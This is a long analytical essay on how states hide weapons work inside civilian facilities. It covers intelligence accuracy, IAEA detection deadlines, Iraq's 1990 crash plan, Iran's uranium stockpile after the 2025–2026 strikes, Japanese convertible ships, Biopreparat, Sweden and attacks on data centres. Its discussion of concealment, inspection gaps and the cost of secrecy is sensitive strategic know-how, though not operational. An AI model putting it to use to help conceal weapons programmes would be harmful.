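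Bollfrass reached almost the opposite result. He calculated that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 per cent of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, examined nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries intended to acquire nuclear weapons. Close to 80 per cent of those he could test were correct. Accuracy improved sharply over the decade, which he attributes to learning from early failures.

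Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers counted. Montgomery counted countries, while Miller counted individual assessments. If an agency made nine correct estimates of a country's programme and one large exaggeration, a count of assessments could show 90 per cent accuracy, while a count of countries could show one overestimated programme. Miller also studied intentions, whereas Montgomery's count concerned capabilities.

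These differences do not fully explain why Montgomery and Bollfrass disagree about the usual direction of error. The two even classify North Korea differently. Bollfrass says American intelligence underestimated it, while Montgomery argued in 2010 for an overestimate, partly because of doubts that North Korea had a developed uranium-enrichment programme. In November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant. This did not prove every earlier warning right, but it weakened the case for an overestimate and shows that accuracy scores depend on what researchers know when they assign them.

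### Programmes missing from the record

Researchers can score an estimate only if the truth later becomes known. The CIA's *Accuracy of Intel Estimates* observes that a great many judgements cannot be checked because the facts are unavailable. This creates a selection problem, because a programme that nobody discovers is not recorded as a failure, and an agency that was fooled can look the same as one that correctly dismissed a suspicion.

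In 1978 Argentina began building a secret uranium-enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and only about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project. None of the American, British and West German assessments that Bollfrass examined mentioned the plant before Argentina announced it in November 1983. The CIA wrote in 1985 that it had known about the plant since 1981. According to a former Argentine official, however, an American nuclear attaché asked to inspect the site after seeing satellite images, and his hosts misled him with a camouflaged visit. Bollfrass thinks the enriched uranium was probably meant for naval propulsion. If Argentina had kept the plant secret and later closed it, historians might now consider those assessments complete.

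The missing cases affect estimates of how often states try. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, count four clear secret nuclear efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Two of them began before 1991. The other two give a rate of about 0.06 a year over 34 years, which Allison and Herzog use to support an assumed rate of 0.05 secret attempts a year. But this counts only discovered programmes, so

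true rate = discovered rate ÷ share of programmes discovered

If outsiders found only half of all programmes, the true rate would be about 0.12 a year. The share they found cannot be estimated from the historical record, which omits programmes that stayed hidden. The discovered cases also probably include more badly hidden programmes than well-hidden ones, so studying them is likely to make detection look easier than it is.

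False alarms can also go unrecorded, since many suspicions remain unresolved without access to the site. Kumchang-ri became a documented false alarm because North Korea admitted visitors.

### Whether AI helps hiders or seekers

Allison and Herzog argue that AI could make secret nuclear programmes harder to detect. Language models may replace some of the scarce experts needed to design and conceal a weapon, and companies have commercial reasons to keep improving them. A smaller team would also have fewer people who could reveal the secret. AI can also help detect these programmes. Intelligence agencies already use pattern-recognition software to look for illicit purchases in trade, financial and shipping records, and AI can speed up the analysis of satellite images. But Allison and Herzog expect official bodies to adopt such tools slowly because of bureaucracy, commercial secrecy and concerns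 about sovereignty.

Montgomery suggested in 2025 that states may struggle to integrate new technologies into nuclear programmes. Past programmes suffered from complexity, weak institutions and a lack of practical know-how. Allison and Herzog reply that commercial AI is so common that many states probably already have people who can use it.

A simulation built to explore this argument is meant to structure analysis, not to forecast, and its inputs are assumptions. An index of states' ability to hide programmes starts at 20, and an index of the ability to detect them starts at 50. The ability to hide grows towards a ceiling of 120, with a doubling time of 36, 25 or 7 months depending on how fast AI advances. Detection improves in two small steps, in the third and seventh years. The simulated chance of at least one undetected attempt to build a weapon within ten years is 16 per cent with slow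 AI progress, 23 per cent with moderate progress and 33 per cent with very fast progress.

Most of this result follows from the date at which hiding overtakes detection. With the fastest progress, this happens after about 1.1 years. For the remaining 8.9 years, an attempt has roughly a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice, because the model keeps the chance of detection at a minimum of 10 per cent. The expected number of undetected attempts is then

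0.05 × 0.9 × 8.9 ≈ 0.40

and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.40), or about 33 per cent. A different assumption about when hiders take the lead would give a different answer.

Allison and Herzog also simulated a large, early investment in detection. It cut the risk from 16 to 0.3 per cent with slow AI progress, but only from 33 to 32 per cent with the fastest. Even with the investment, the detection index stops at 82, while the index for hiding can reach 120, so under these assumptions hiders always win if AI advances quickly enough. If states also make more attempts once detection looks weak, the simulated risk with the fastest progress rises to 76 per cent without the investment and 59 per cent with it.

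AI could help seekers considerably by reducing false alarms. In the example of 1,000 factories, cutting the share of civilian sites wrongly flagged from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent would leave about four suspects, nearly half of them military. It is uncertain whether AI can achieve this against a state that is trying to deceive it. Allison and Herzog report early promise from AI analysis of heat images, but note that automatic detection remains difficult because states disguise the signatures of nuclear work.

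## Delay: how quickly civilian capacity becomes military capacity

Iraq had to build Al Hakam, but it already had a vaccine plant at Al Dawrah. Existing civilian capacity can therefore speed up a covert programme, although the state still has to convert that capacity, and hiding the work can slow progress.

Three clocks separate these effects. Construction time is the time needed to put up buildings and install equipment. Conversion time starts when the government decides to put a civilian plant, or the material in it, to military use. Secrecy delay is the extra time that hiding takes, for example when staff buy parts through front companies or stop work during an inspection. If the stages follow one another,

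time to capability = construction time still needed + conversion time + secrecy delay

In practice they can overlap, since engineers can test parts of a weapon while builders are still finishing the plant.

### The time a rival has left

A rival can do little about construction that has an innocent explanation. Once conversion begins, its position depends on

margin = conversion time − (time to detect the conversion + time to respond)

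where conversion time includes any secrecy delay. If conversion takes twelve months, detection three and a response four, the rival has five months to spare. If conversion takes only two months, the same rival is five months too late. Responses can be slow even when suspicion is strong, as they were at Kumchang-ri.

The formula also shows why a state might accept a slower programme. Suppose open conversion takes four months, and a rival notices after one month and needs two more to respond. The rival's response is then ready a month before the conversion is complete. If hiding the work lengthens conversion to seven months but delays detection until the sixth, the response is ready a month after the conversion is complete.

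When conversion is very quick, a rival that waits for proof will always respond too late, so it may be tempted to act against the civilian capacity before anyone has decided to convert it.

### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The IAEA builds a similar comparison into its inspection rules, starting with the significant quantity. This is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the agency can no longer rule out a bomb, set at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that most readily sustains a chain reaction, makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share, and uranium is highly enriched at 20 per cent or more.

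The agency then sets a timeliness goal, the longest time it wants between a diversion and its detection. The goal depends on how much work the material still needs.

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium and unused highly enriched uranium | Days for metal, weeks for other pure forms | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | One to three months | Three months |
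| Natural and low-enriched uranium | Three to twelve months | One year |

According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the estimates assume that the state already has all the secret facilities it needs, has tested its processes with substitute materials, and has made and tested every non-nuclear part of the bomb. Under these conditions, the IAEA holds that detection time should roughly match conversion time. It may accept longer detection times in a country where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

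If detection takes as long as conversion, no time is left for a response. The one-month detection goal for plutonium metal is even looser, because it is longer than the estimated conversion time. The rules make more sense as a deterrent than as a guarantee that a response will come in time. Few states have everything ready in advance, so most would need longer than the estimates suggest, and a state that expects to be caught within a month may decide not to try.

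Critics have long argued that the significant quantities are too large. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and in the 1990s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a technically capable state could build a bomb with much less. Defenders reply that the figures are meant for a state's first bomb and allow for material lost during processing. But the allowance for losses weakens this defence, because the assumed bomb then contains less than the official 8 kilograms of plutonium, which is closer to the critics' figure than it looks.

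If a bomb needs only half a significant quantity, inspectors could meet all their goals and still miss the theft of enough material to make one. Lower thresholds would require more inspections, and at plants that handle tonnes of material, measurement errors can already hide the loss of several kilograms a year.

### Iraq's crash plan of 1990

Iraq had highly enriched uranium, under IAEA safeguards, in the fuel of research reactors supplied by France and the Soviet Union. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait and facing a possible American-led attack, the government ordered its scientists to recover the uranium for a bomb. NTI's *Iraq Nuclear Overview* gives the codename as Project 601 and reports an IAEA estimate that the plan could have yielded about 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

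By January 1991 Iraq was ready to start recovering uranium from the fuel of its Soviet-supplied reactor, according to FAS. The coalition's air campaign began that month. IAEA inspectors returned in May with orders to find the fuel, which IAEA staff feared Iraq had removed and hidden. The fuel appeared to be intact.

The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* quotes an American intelligence estimate from the time that Iraq, given highly enriched uranium, could build a device in six months to a year. According to the estimate, the device would have had many problems and been too big for a missile. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* judged that the crash plan could have produced one or two weapons, in 1991 at the earliest. Iraq's separate effort to enrich its own uranium would probably have led to a small arsenal by the mid-1990s. If these judgements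 are right, the civilian fuel could have brought the first weapon forward by several years.

The plan shows why the interval between inspections matters. With inspections every six months, Iraq could have removed the fuel just after one visit and, on the faster American estimate, completed a device by the next. Monthly visits would have revealed the loss with about five months left.

But even frequent counts would have missed about the first five months of the plan, when Iraqi engineers were preparing to process the fuel but had left it where the inspectors expected it to be. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* notes that the crash plan came to light through the much wider inspection rights that the UN Security Council granted after the war.

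The amount of material is also relevant to the dispute about significant quantities. Twenty-five kilograms of highly enriched uranium contain somewhat less than 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so Iraq's total would have fallen just short of one significant quantity. Yet the Washington Institute thought it might have been enough for two weapons.

### Iran: from secret plants to an unverified stockpile

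In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group publicly revealed a nuclear site at Natanz, where Iran was building an enrichment plant it had not declared. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building another, inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran had told the IAEA about Fordow only a few days earlier.

Both disclosures came before the plants had enriched any uranium, when a rival still had years to respond. How early inspectors learn of a plant depends partly on a reporting rule. Under the original version, a state normally has to give the IAEA design information at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives. A revised version requires it as soon as the state decides to build. Iran argued in 2009 that the original version applied to Fordow, which the IAEA disputed. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that Iran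 stopped applying the revised version again in February 2021, and that it is the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not apply it.

After the disclosures, Iran placed both plants under safeguards and continued to enrich uranium openly, which it said was for peaceful purposes. Its rivals then focused mainly on breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the 2015 nuclear agreement, the Obama administration put this at two to three months. Under the agreement, Iran accepted limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief, and the administration said the limits would extend breakout time to at least a year.

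The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran's breakout time was probably less than a week. It also judged that Iran was almost certainly not producing nuclear weapons.

Breakout time covers only producing the uranium, so it is shorter than the full conversion time. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran could make enough material for a weapon in less than two weeks but would need several more months to build the weapon. Those months help a rival only if it can still find and stop the work. Finding it is harder than it is for inspectors to check a declared stockpile, because a team can assemble a bomb in an ordinary, undeclared building.

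#### The strikes and the loss of access

Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 June 2025, and the United States attacked three on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In July the Pentagon said the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by one to two years. An early American intelligence assessment, leaked in June, had suggested a delay of only a few months.

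The IAEA estimated that just before the attacks Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, said the stockpile could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs if it chose to, but that this did not mean Iran had one. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that IAEA guidelines call for such material to be verified every month. By November 2026 inspectors had been unable to verify the stockpile for seventeen months.

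IAEA inspectors lost access in stages. The agency withdrew them at the end of June 2025, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. The IAEA (2025) told its board in November that inspectors had returned to many of the sites the strikes had not affected. They had not returned to the bombed sites. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November.

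In February 2026 the agency told Iran that commercial satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. Images of vehicles cannot show whether any uranium left the tunnels. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and within days images showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz.

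In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station in June and again in September, but they did not visit any of the bombed sites.

#### The position in November 2026

In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes that in September the agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years. The agency does not know where the missing uranium is, so its report is not evidence of diversion. The uranium may still lie under the rubble, or Iran may have moved it.

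According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA also does not know exactly where one of Iran's enrichment plants is or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran declared the new plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began.

Iran told the agency that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. It also raised concerns about the confidentiality of inspectors' information after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Such a refusal is weak evidence of a weapons project, as it was in Iraq in the 1990s. Iran's position had not softened by late November, when its nuclear chief said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes,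 and that Iran had built underground because of American and Israeli threats (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

The strikes had opposite effects on a rival's margin. They probably lengthened the time Iran would need, because it would have to repair or replace its enrichment plants. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that in October Grossi saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild damaged sites. But the loss of access means outsiders would take longer to notice a new effort. Before June 2025 the inspectors knew how much material Iran had and where most of it was. Official estimates of breakout time now depend on guesses about the amount and location of that material, and about a plant that no inspector has seen.

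### Japan's convertible ships

In the 1930s the Japanese navy ordered several support ships that it could later convert into aircraft carriers. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited a country's total carrier tonnage, but submarine tenders, which supply submarines at sea, did not count towards that total. Japan could therefore build much of a carrier in advance. This hid one military purpose behind another, but the plan depended on conversion time just as one involving a civilian plant would.

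The submarine tender *Taigei* entered service in March 1934. Japanese planners reportedly expected to convert a ship of this kind into a carrier in about three months. The navy withdrew the *Taigei* from service on 12 December 1941, days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and returned it to service as the carrier *Ryūhō* on 30 November 1942. The conversion took 353 days, almost four times as long as planned. Building the original ship, from keel laying to completion, had also taken 353 days.

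Part of the overrun was bad luck, since an American bomber hit the ship in dock in April 1942. But the shipyard also had to replace the ship's unreliable diesel engines with steam turbines, which could hardly have fit into a three-month schedule. The planners had assumed that the ship needed only a flight deck to become a carrier, but some of its existing parts were unsuitable.

Other conversions were slow too. The tender *Takasaki*, launched in June 1936, never served as a tender and became the carrier *Zuihō* only in December 1940, although the conversion took up just part of that time. After losing four carriers at Midway in June 1942, Japan decided to convert the seaplane carrier *Chiyoda*. It rejoined the fleet in December 1943, eighteen months after the battle, and American forces sank it ten months later.

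Japan also converted civilian ships into aircraft carriers, which saved time partly because the resulting carriers were less capable. *Hiyō* and *Jun'yō* began in 1939 as luxury passenger liners, which the navy had subsidised with conversion in mind. Both were ready in 1942, and each could carry about 54 aircraft. But they reached only 25.5 knots, much slower than Japan's best purpose-built carriers, because a liner does not need a warship's speed.

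Even the late conversions were quicker than building a new carrier. Japan laid down the *Taihō* as a carrier in July 1941, and it entered service 32 months later, in March 1944. Converting the *Ryūhō* took less than twelve months.

### Where the time is saved

Entanglement saves the most time on construction. Iraq's reactor fuel offered a way to bypass an enrichment programme that needed several more years, and Japan's tenders and liners gave it hulls that it would otherwise have had to build during a war. The remaining military work was still difficult in both cases. Iraq's engineers spent five months preparing to recover uranium from the fuel but recovered none, and Japan's shipyards took much longer than planned to convert the *Ryūhō*.

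Entanglement can also shorten conversion time, but only if the civilian work comes close to the military product. Iran's breakout time fell from at least a year to about a week because Iran enriched uranium openly, under a peaceful justification, to levels not far below weapons grade. It completed most of the slow work before any decision to build a bomb. By contrast, the Japanese navy could not install a carrier's engines in advance in a ship designed for different ones. Computing may be closer to Iran's case, since a chip can train a different model without being rebuilt.

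A rival's estimate of conversion time is therefore least reliable when nobody has tried the conversion before. The IAEA deliberately assumes that a state has rehearsed everything, so its estimates are short. The Japanese planners made a similar assumption about their own ships and were wrong by about nine months. A rival may attack a plant that posed no immediate danger if it overestimates the speed of conversion, or respond too late if it underestimates it.

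## Cost: what shared facilities save and what secrecy adds

Using a civilian plant can save money as well as time. But hiding the work costs money, and people who never agreed to the arrangement bear some of that cost.

Historians have no standard way of dividing up these costs, so the four-part accounting used here is only a working tool. It extends the simpler formula for expected cost by splitting the money spent into two parts:

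expected cost = facilities and staff still needed + expense of secrecy + civilian losses + (probability of being caught × penalty)

Sharing facilities reduces the first part of the cost. Secrecy adds the expense of false paperwork, duplicate equipment and compartments, which limit each worker's knowledge to part of a project. Civilian losses include lower quality and lost output, such as vaccines that a plant does not make or computing time that a data centre cannot sell. Penalties include economic sanctions, which some states with nuclear energy programmes have faced, and the destruction of a plant.

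The invented figures below compare a separate, secret weapons plant with a civilian plant that hides the same work. The penalty for being caught is $200 million in both cases. The chance of being caught is 20 per cent for the separate plant and 30 per cent for the civilian one, where more outsiders might notice the weapons work.

| Cost in $ million | Separate secret plant | Shared civilian plant |
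|---|---|---|
| Facilities and staff | 100 | 60 |
| Secrecy | 10 | 25 |
| Civilian losses | 0 | 15 |
| Expected penalty | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 150 | 160 |

Sharing saves $40 million on facilities and staff, but the total cost still rises by $10 million. Sharing would be cheaper only if the chance of being caught were below 25 per cent.

Iraq's known precautions at Al Dawrah during production were modest, so it probably spent little on the first two parts. The civilian side bore heavier costs from the lost vaccine production and the later damage to the plant.

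### Biopreparat

Biopreparat was a network of nominally civilian Soviet institutes and factories that worked on biological weapons under the cover of making medicines. The Soviet armed forces had studied such weapons in their own laboratories since the 1920s. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), a top-secret decree of 1971 ordered Biopreparat's creation as part of a new programme based on genetic engineering. A second decree in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave Soviet institutes a genuine civilian reason to expand. By then the Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons.

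Yuri Ovchinnikov, the scientist who did most to win support for the programme, may have cared little about weapons. He was a leading biochemist who advised the Politburo, and he knew that Soviet biology was far behind the West. Several former weapons scientists said in interviews that he used the military programme to gain political influence and to direct money to researchers he favoured. He reportedly complained that the party would not pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon, although Zilinskas acknowledges that the remark may be apocryphal. If Ovchinnikov was right, some civilian biology would have received even less money without the weapons work, so it is hard to estimate how much civilian research lost because of the programme.

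Estimates of Biopreparat's size differ widely, partly because sources count different things. FAS's *Biological Weapons* lists about forty Biopreparat facilities and puts peak staff for the entire Soviet programme at 25,000 to 32,000. Higher estimates put Biopreparat alone at 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees, with another 15,000 people in military laboratories. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and factories, but includes some that belonged to the Academy of Sciences and to the health and agriculture ministries.

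The share of civilian work is also disputed. FAS reports that the staff was split about evenly between new weapons and cures and antidotes, while a lower estimate puts civilian work at never much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any site. Both could be right if many of the cures were meant to protect Soviet troops. If the lower estimate is right, Biopreparat saved little on buildings and equipment, because the state had to pay for most of them as weapons facilities. The civilian label would have been more useful for recruiting scientists and explaining what the buildings were for.

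Maintaining the cover took money and staff. Some sites were workshops, garages or cover operations. Biopreparat operated alongside the older military laboratories, which had a separate budget, and several institutes sometimes received the same project to see which had the best idea. Competition can speed up research, so not all of this duplication was a cost of secrecy. Zilinskas writes that the biological weapons programme was classified more highly than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal, and that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions. The KGB, the Soviet security service, also made scientists attend briefings where it told them that the United States was still developing biological weapons, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

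Compartments are worth paying for because every person who understands a secret programme could expose it. If 1,000 people know enough to do so, for example, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of defecting in any year, the chance of at least one defection over fifteen years is about 78 per cent. If compartments reduce the number of people to 100, the chance falls to about 14 per cent.

Biopreparat kept its main secret for about fifteen years. In March 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected and described the programme to British and American intelligence officials. A joint British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Kanatjan Alibekov, the organisation's first deputy chief, left in 1992 and confirmed that the programme had been massive and still existed, according to *Soviet biological weapons program*. That April,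 President Boris Yeltsin decreed an end to offensive research, and that year he also said publicly that the programme had violated the convention.

Britain and the United States still suspected that some work continued, and challenged Russia about it as late as 1993. Western governments also helped convert former weapons laboratories to civilian research. Russian officials later went back to describing the programme as purely defensive. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that the programme's most important facilities were still closed to outsiders when a major history appeared in 2012. These consequences were mild compared with Iraq's, but the Soviet Union collapsed between the first defection and Yeltsin's admission, so nobody knows what penalty a surviving Soviet government would have faced.

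### Whether secrecy damages the research

Compartments may also make the science worse. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge inside a weapons programme. Much of what laboratory scientists know is tacit, meaning it is hard to write down and passes between people who work together for a long time. Scientists who cannot discuss their failures with colleagues elsewhere may repeat them. This is especially serious in biology, because living organisms behave less predictably than the materials in a nuclear weapon.

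Her 2014 book of the same name draws on interviews with former weapons scientists in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan. Soviet institutes were often far apart, and advances at one did not spread to the rest. The KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility, and staff often falsified results. Moving production to a new site led to long delays and repeated failures. After 1972, when the convention forced the programme to operate illegally, its resources grew enormously, but in her view it never turned genetically engineered organisms into weapons. Zilinskas credits the programme with enhancing several properties of bacteria and viruses. Both accounts can be true if these successes were limited to the laboratory.

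Iraq's biological programme employed only about a hundred people. According to Ouagrham-Gormley's book, the government chose staff for loyalty over scientific skill, and fear and violence distorted their decisions. Secrecy and frequent interruptions made it harder for the remaining experts to build on earlier work. Iraq had filled bombs and missile warheads by the end of 1990, but Ouagrham-Gormley does not count these as working weapons because, by her definition, a weapon must be able to cause mass casualties.

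This evidence fits her argument but does not isolate the effect of secrecy. The American programme was legal until it ended, yet it also disappointed the armed forces, a result the book attributes to poor coordination and low political priority. Soviet scientists also faced economic shortages and political interference. Comparing the Soviet programme before and after 1972 does not isolate the effect either, because genetic engineering was harder than the earlier work.

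Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, largely praise Ouagrham-Gormley's book but raise several objections. Jacques Hymans asks how the Soviet programme accomplished anything if it was so badly organised. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have protected scientists from Moscow's interference, whereas Iraqi scientists could not escape Saddam Hussein's. If so, compartments helped the programme as well as hindering it. Ouagrham-Gormley replies that Soviet scientists were far from autonomous, and that some facility directors made progress by overcoming the system's restrictions. She adds that freedom did not guarantee success, since South Africa's government left its programme alone and the director used the programme's resources for personal gain.

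Two reviewers questioned whether the barriers to making biological weapons would last, though none claimed they had already fallen. Lynn Eden asked how much tacit knowledge would still matter with CRISPR, a gene-editing method introduced in 2012 that is much easier to use than earlier ones. Alexander Montgomery argued that the Soviet programme had too many other problems to be a good test of what genetic engineering can do. His objection is strong, because a badly run programme might fail even with a very useful tool.

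George Mason University (2024) reports Ouagrham-Gormley's later view that new tools, including AI, do not remove the barrier because they require new kinds of expertise. Allison and Herzog, by contrast, expect language models to replace some of the scarce experts in nuclear programmes. Her view predates the much more capable AI systems of 2025 and 2026, and evidence from older weapons programmes cannot settle the question. If AI let a smaller team do the same work, compartments would cost less because fewer people would need to share what they knew.

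### Sweden's heavy-water reactors

After the Second World War, Sweden planned reactors that could produce electricity and keep open the option of a nuclear weapon. It chose reactors that use heavy water, which absorbs few neutrons, so they could run on natural uranium and did not need an enrichment plant. Their used fuel would contain plutonium, which a reprocessing plant could separate for a bomb.

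The choice also had a civilian justification, because Sweden had its own uranium, and using natural-uranium fuel would make it less dependent on foreign suppliers. *Sweden has long opposed nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that planners tied the weapons programme to the civilian one partly from necessity and partly to disguise the weapons work. The disguise was incomplete, because serious public debate about nuclear weapons began in 1954, according to *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* in Physics Today.

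Independence was expensive for Sweden's nuclear weapons programme. The United States did not share information about nuclear weapons, so Swedish scientists had to start from scratch. American heavy water came with a right to inspect the facilities that used it, and Arms Control Wonk (2009) reports that Sweden secretly bought five tonnes from Norway, which attached no such condition. Sweden also hoped to build its own large heavy-water plant at Ljungaverk, but never did.

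The two purposes also placed conflicting demands on the design. Plutonium is best for weapons if the fuel spends only a short time in the reactor, while an electricity company wants to use its fuel for as long as possible. *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010) lists the tension between civilian power and weapons among the reasons Sweden gave up the weapons option.

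Sweden's weapons plan looked cheaper when its budget left out facilities it would need. *Swedish nuclear weapons program* reports that estimates of time and cost rose sharply around 1960, when the plan had to include a uranium plant, a heavy-water reactor and a reprocessing plant, none of which had been in the 1958 drafts. A shared facility can make a weapon look inexpensive in this way even if the country saves very little overall.

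By the mid-1960s, Sweden had replaced the heavy-water design in its plans with reactors that use ordinary water. The heavy-water reactor at Ågesta, south of Stockholm, served only civilian purposes. A second one, at Marviken, never went into production. Sweden also abandoned its plans for a reprocessing plant, according to *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden*, a study of cooperation between civilian and military researchers.

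The spending still gave Sweden the option of building nuclear weapons. Jonter concludes that by 1968 it could have produced them within a few years. He gives several reasons why Sweden stopped, including public opposition, American pressure and stronger international norms against nuclear weapons. Wennstrom, writing in The Spectator, adds an American promise of protection and the armed forces' concerns about cost. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

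Marviken was a large civilian loss, but the weapons option was only partly responsible. Sweden might have chosen heavy water for energy independence alone, and countries with no interest in weapons have also built reactors that failed commercially.

### Why the cost figures are weak

Few covert programmes leave audited budgets. According to Zilinskas, all the official Soviet documents on offensive biological weapons from the time remain classified. He also notes that a two-volume study based on interviews with former senior Soviet military planners does not contain the word "biological". The study therefore contains no information about the programme's costs. The interviewees may have known nothing about the programme or may have kept quiet.

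The published figures for Biopreparat's cost and staff are hard to reconcile. By one estimate, the programme cost at least 1.5 billion roubles in its first fifteen years. With 50,000 employees, that would be 2,000 roubles per person a year. This was roughly an average Soviet wage around 1980, so it would leave almost nothing for buildings and equipment. The staff was presumably smaller in the early years, but either the cost estimate is probably too low or the staff estimate too high.

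Ouagrham-Gormley's book puts the cost of the Soviet programme at about $35 billion over sixty years, compared with $700 million for the American one over twenty-seven. The Soviet Union spent roughly twenty times as much per year. Secrecy may explain some of the difference, but the Soviet programme was also much larger, and Soviet prices are hard to convert into dollars because the state set them. For Iraq, the book puts the cost at more than $80 million for the last five years, which is at the upper end of UNMOVIC's estimate of tens of millions for the whole programme.

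Isolating the cost of secrecy would require two versions of the same programme, one open and one secret, and no such pair exists. The historical cases show what kinds of cost arise, but not whether secrecy typically adds 10 per cent to a programme's budget or doubles it.

### Risks to civilians

Accidents and attacks can make weapons work harmful to people who have no part in it. In 1937 the deputy director of a Soviet biological weapons institute near Moscow unknowingly infected himself with plague and travelled to the city, where he infected two other people. All three died. The government then moved the institute to an island about 350 kilometres away, as Zilinskas recounts. A state that hides weapons work in a civilian plant cannot easily isolate it in this way without losing its cover.

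In wartime an enemy may attack a shared site, and the site's civilian users then lose a service even if they knew nothing about the military work. Mistaken suspicion can cause the same loss, as when the coalition bombed an Iraqi baby-milk factory in 1991.

Commercial data centres are now at risk of attack too. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reported that Iranian drones directly struck two in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near one in Bahrain, damaging it. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* described the attack as one of the first direct military hits on a major cloud provider's data centre.

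The disruption at first appeared local and limited. Cloud companies spread their work across several buildings so that if one fails, the others can take over, but this offers less protection when an attack damages several at once. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported in September that Amazon data centres in both countries were still offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some customers had permanently lost data.

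These reports do not establish that the damaged buildings were doing military work. But NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* points out that the private companies that run most data centres also work with armed forces, so an enemy may see their buildings as military targets. The buildings' guards, fences and cameras are designed to keep intruders out and offer no defence against missiles.

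After the strikes, Amazon advised its customers in the region to move their work elsewhere. When a data centre secretly serves an army, its other customers don't know to do this before a war begins, or to ask for a lower price in return for the risk.

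## Whether civilian nuclear industries have helped hidden weapons programmes

Sharing civilian facilities can reduce what a state spends on weapons but also raise its chance of being caught. Researchers have studied this trade-off most closely for nuclear energy, and they disagree about which effect is larger. Fuhrmann (2012), in *Atomic Assistance*, argued that civilian nuclear aid makes states more likely to seek and build nuclear weapons. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, replied that nuclear power programmes make little difference overall, because they also bring closer foreign scrutiny and costlier sanctions. Both counted open weapons programmes as well as secret ones, so their results apply only indirectly to hidden programmes.

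### How civilian aid could lead to weapons

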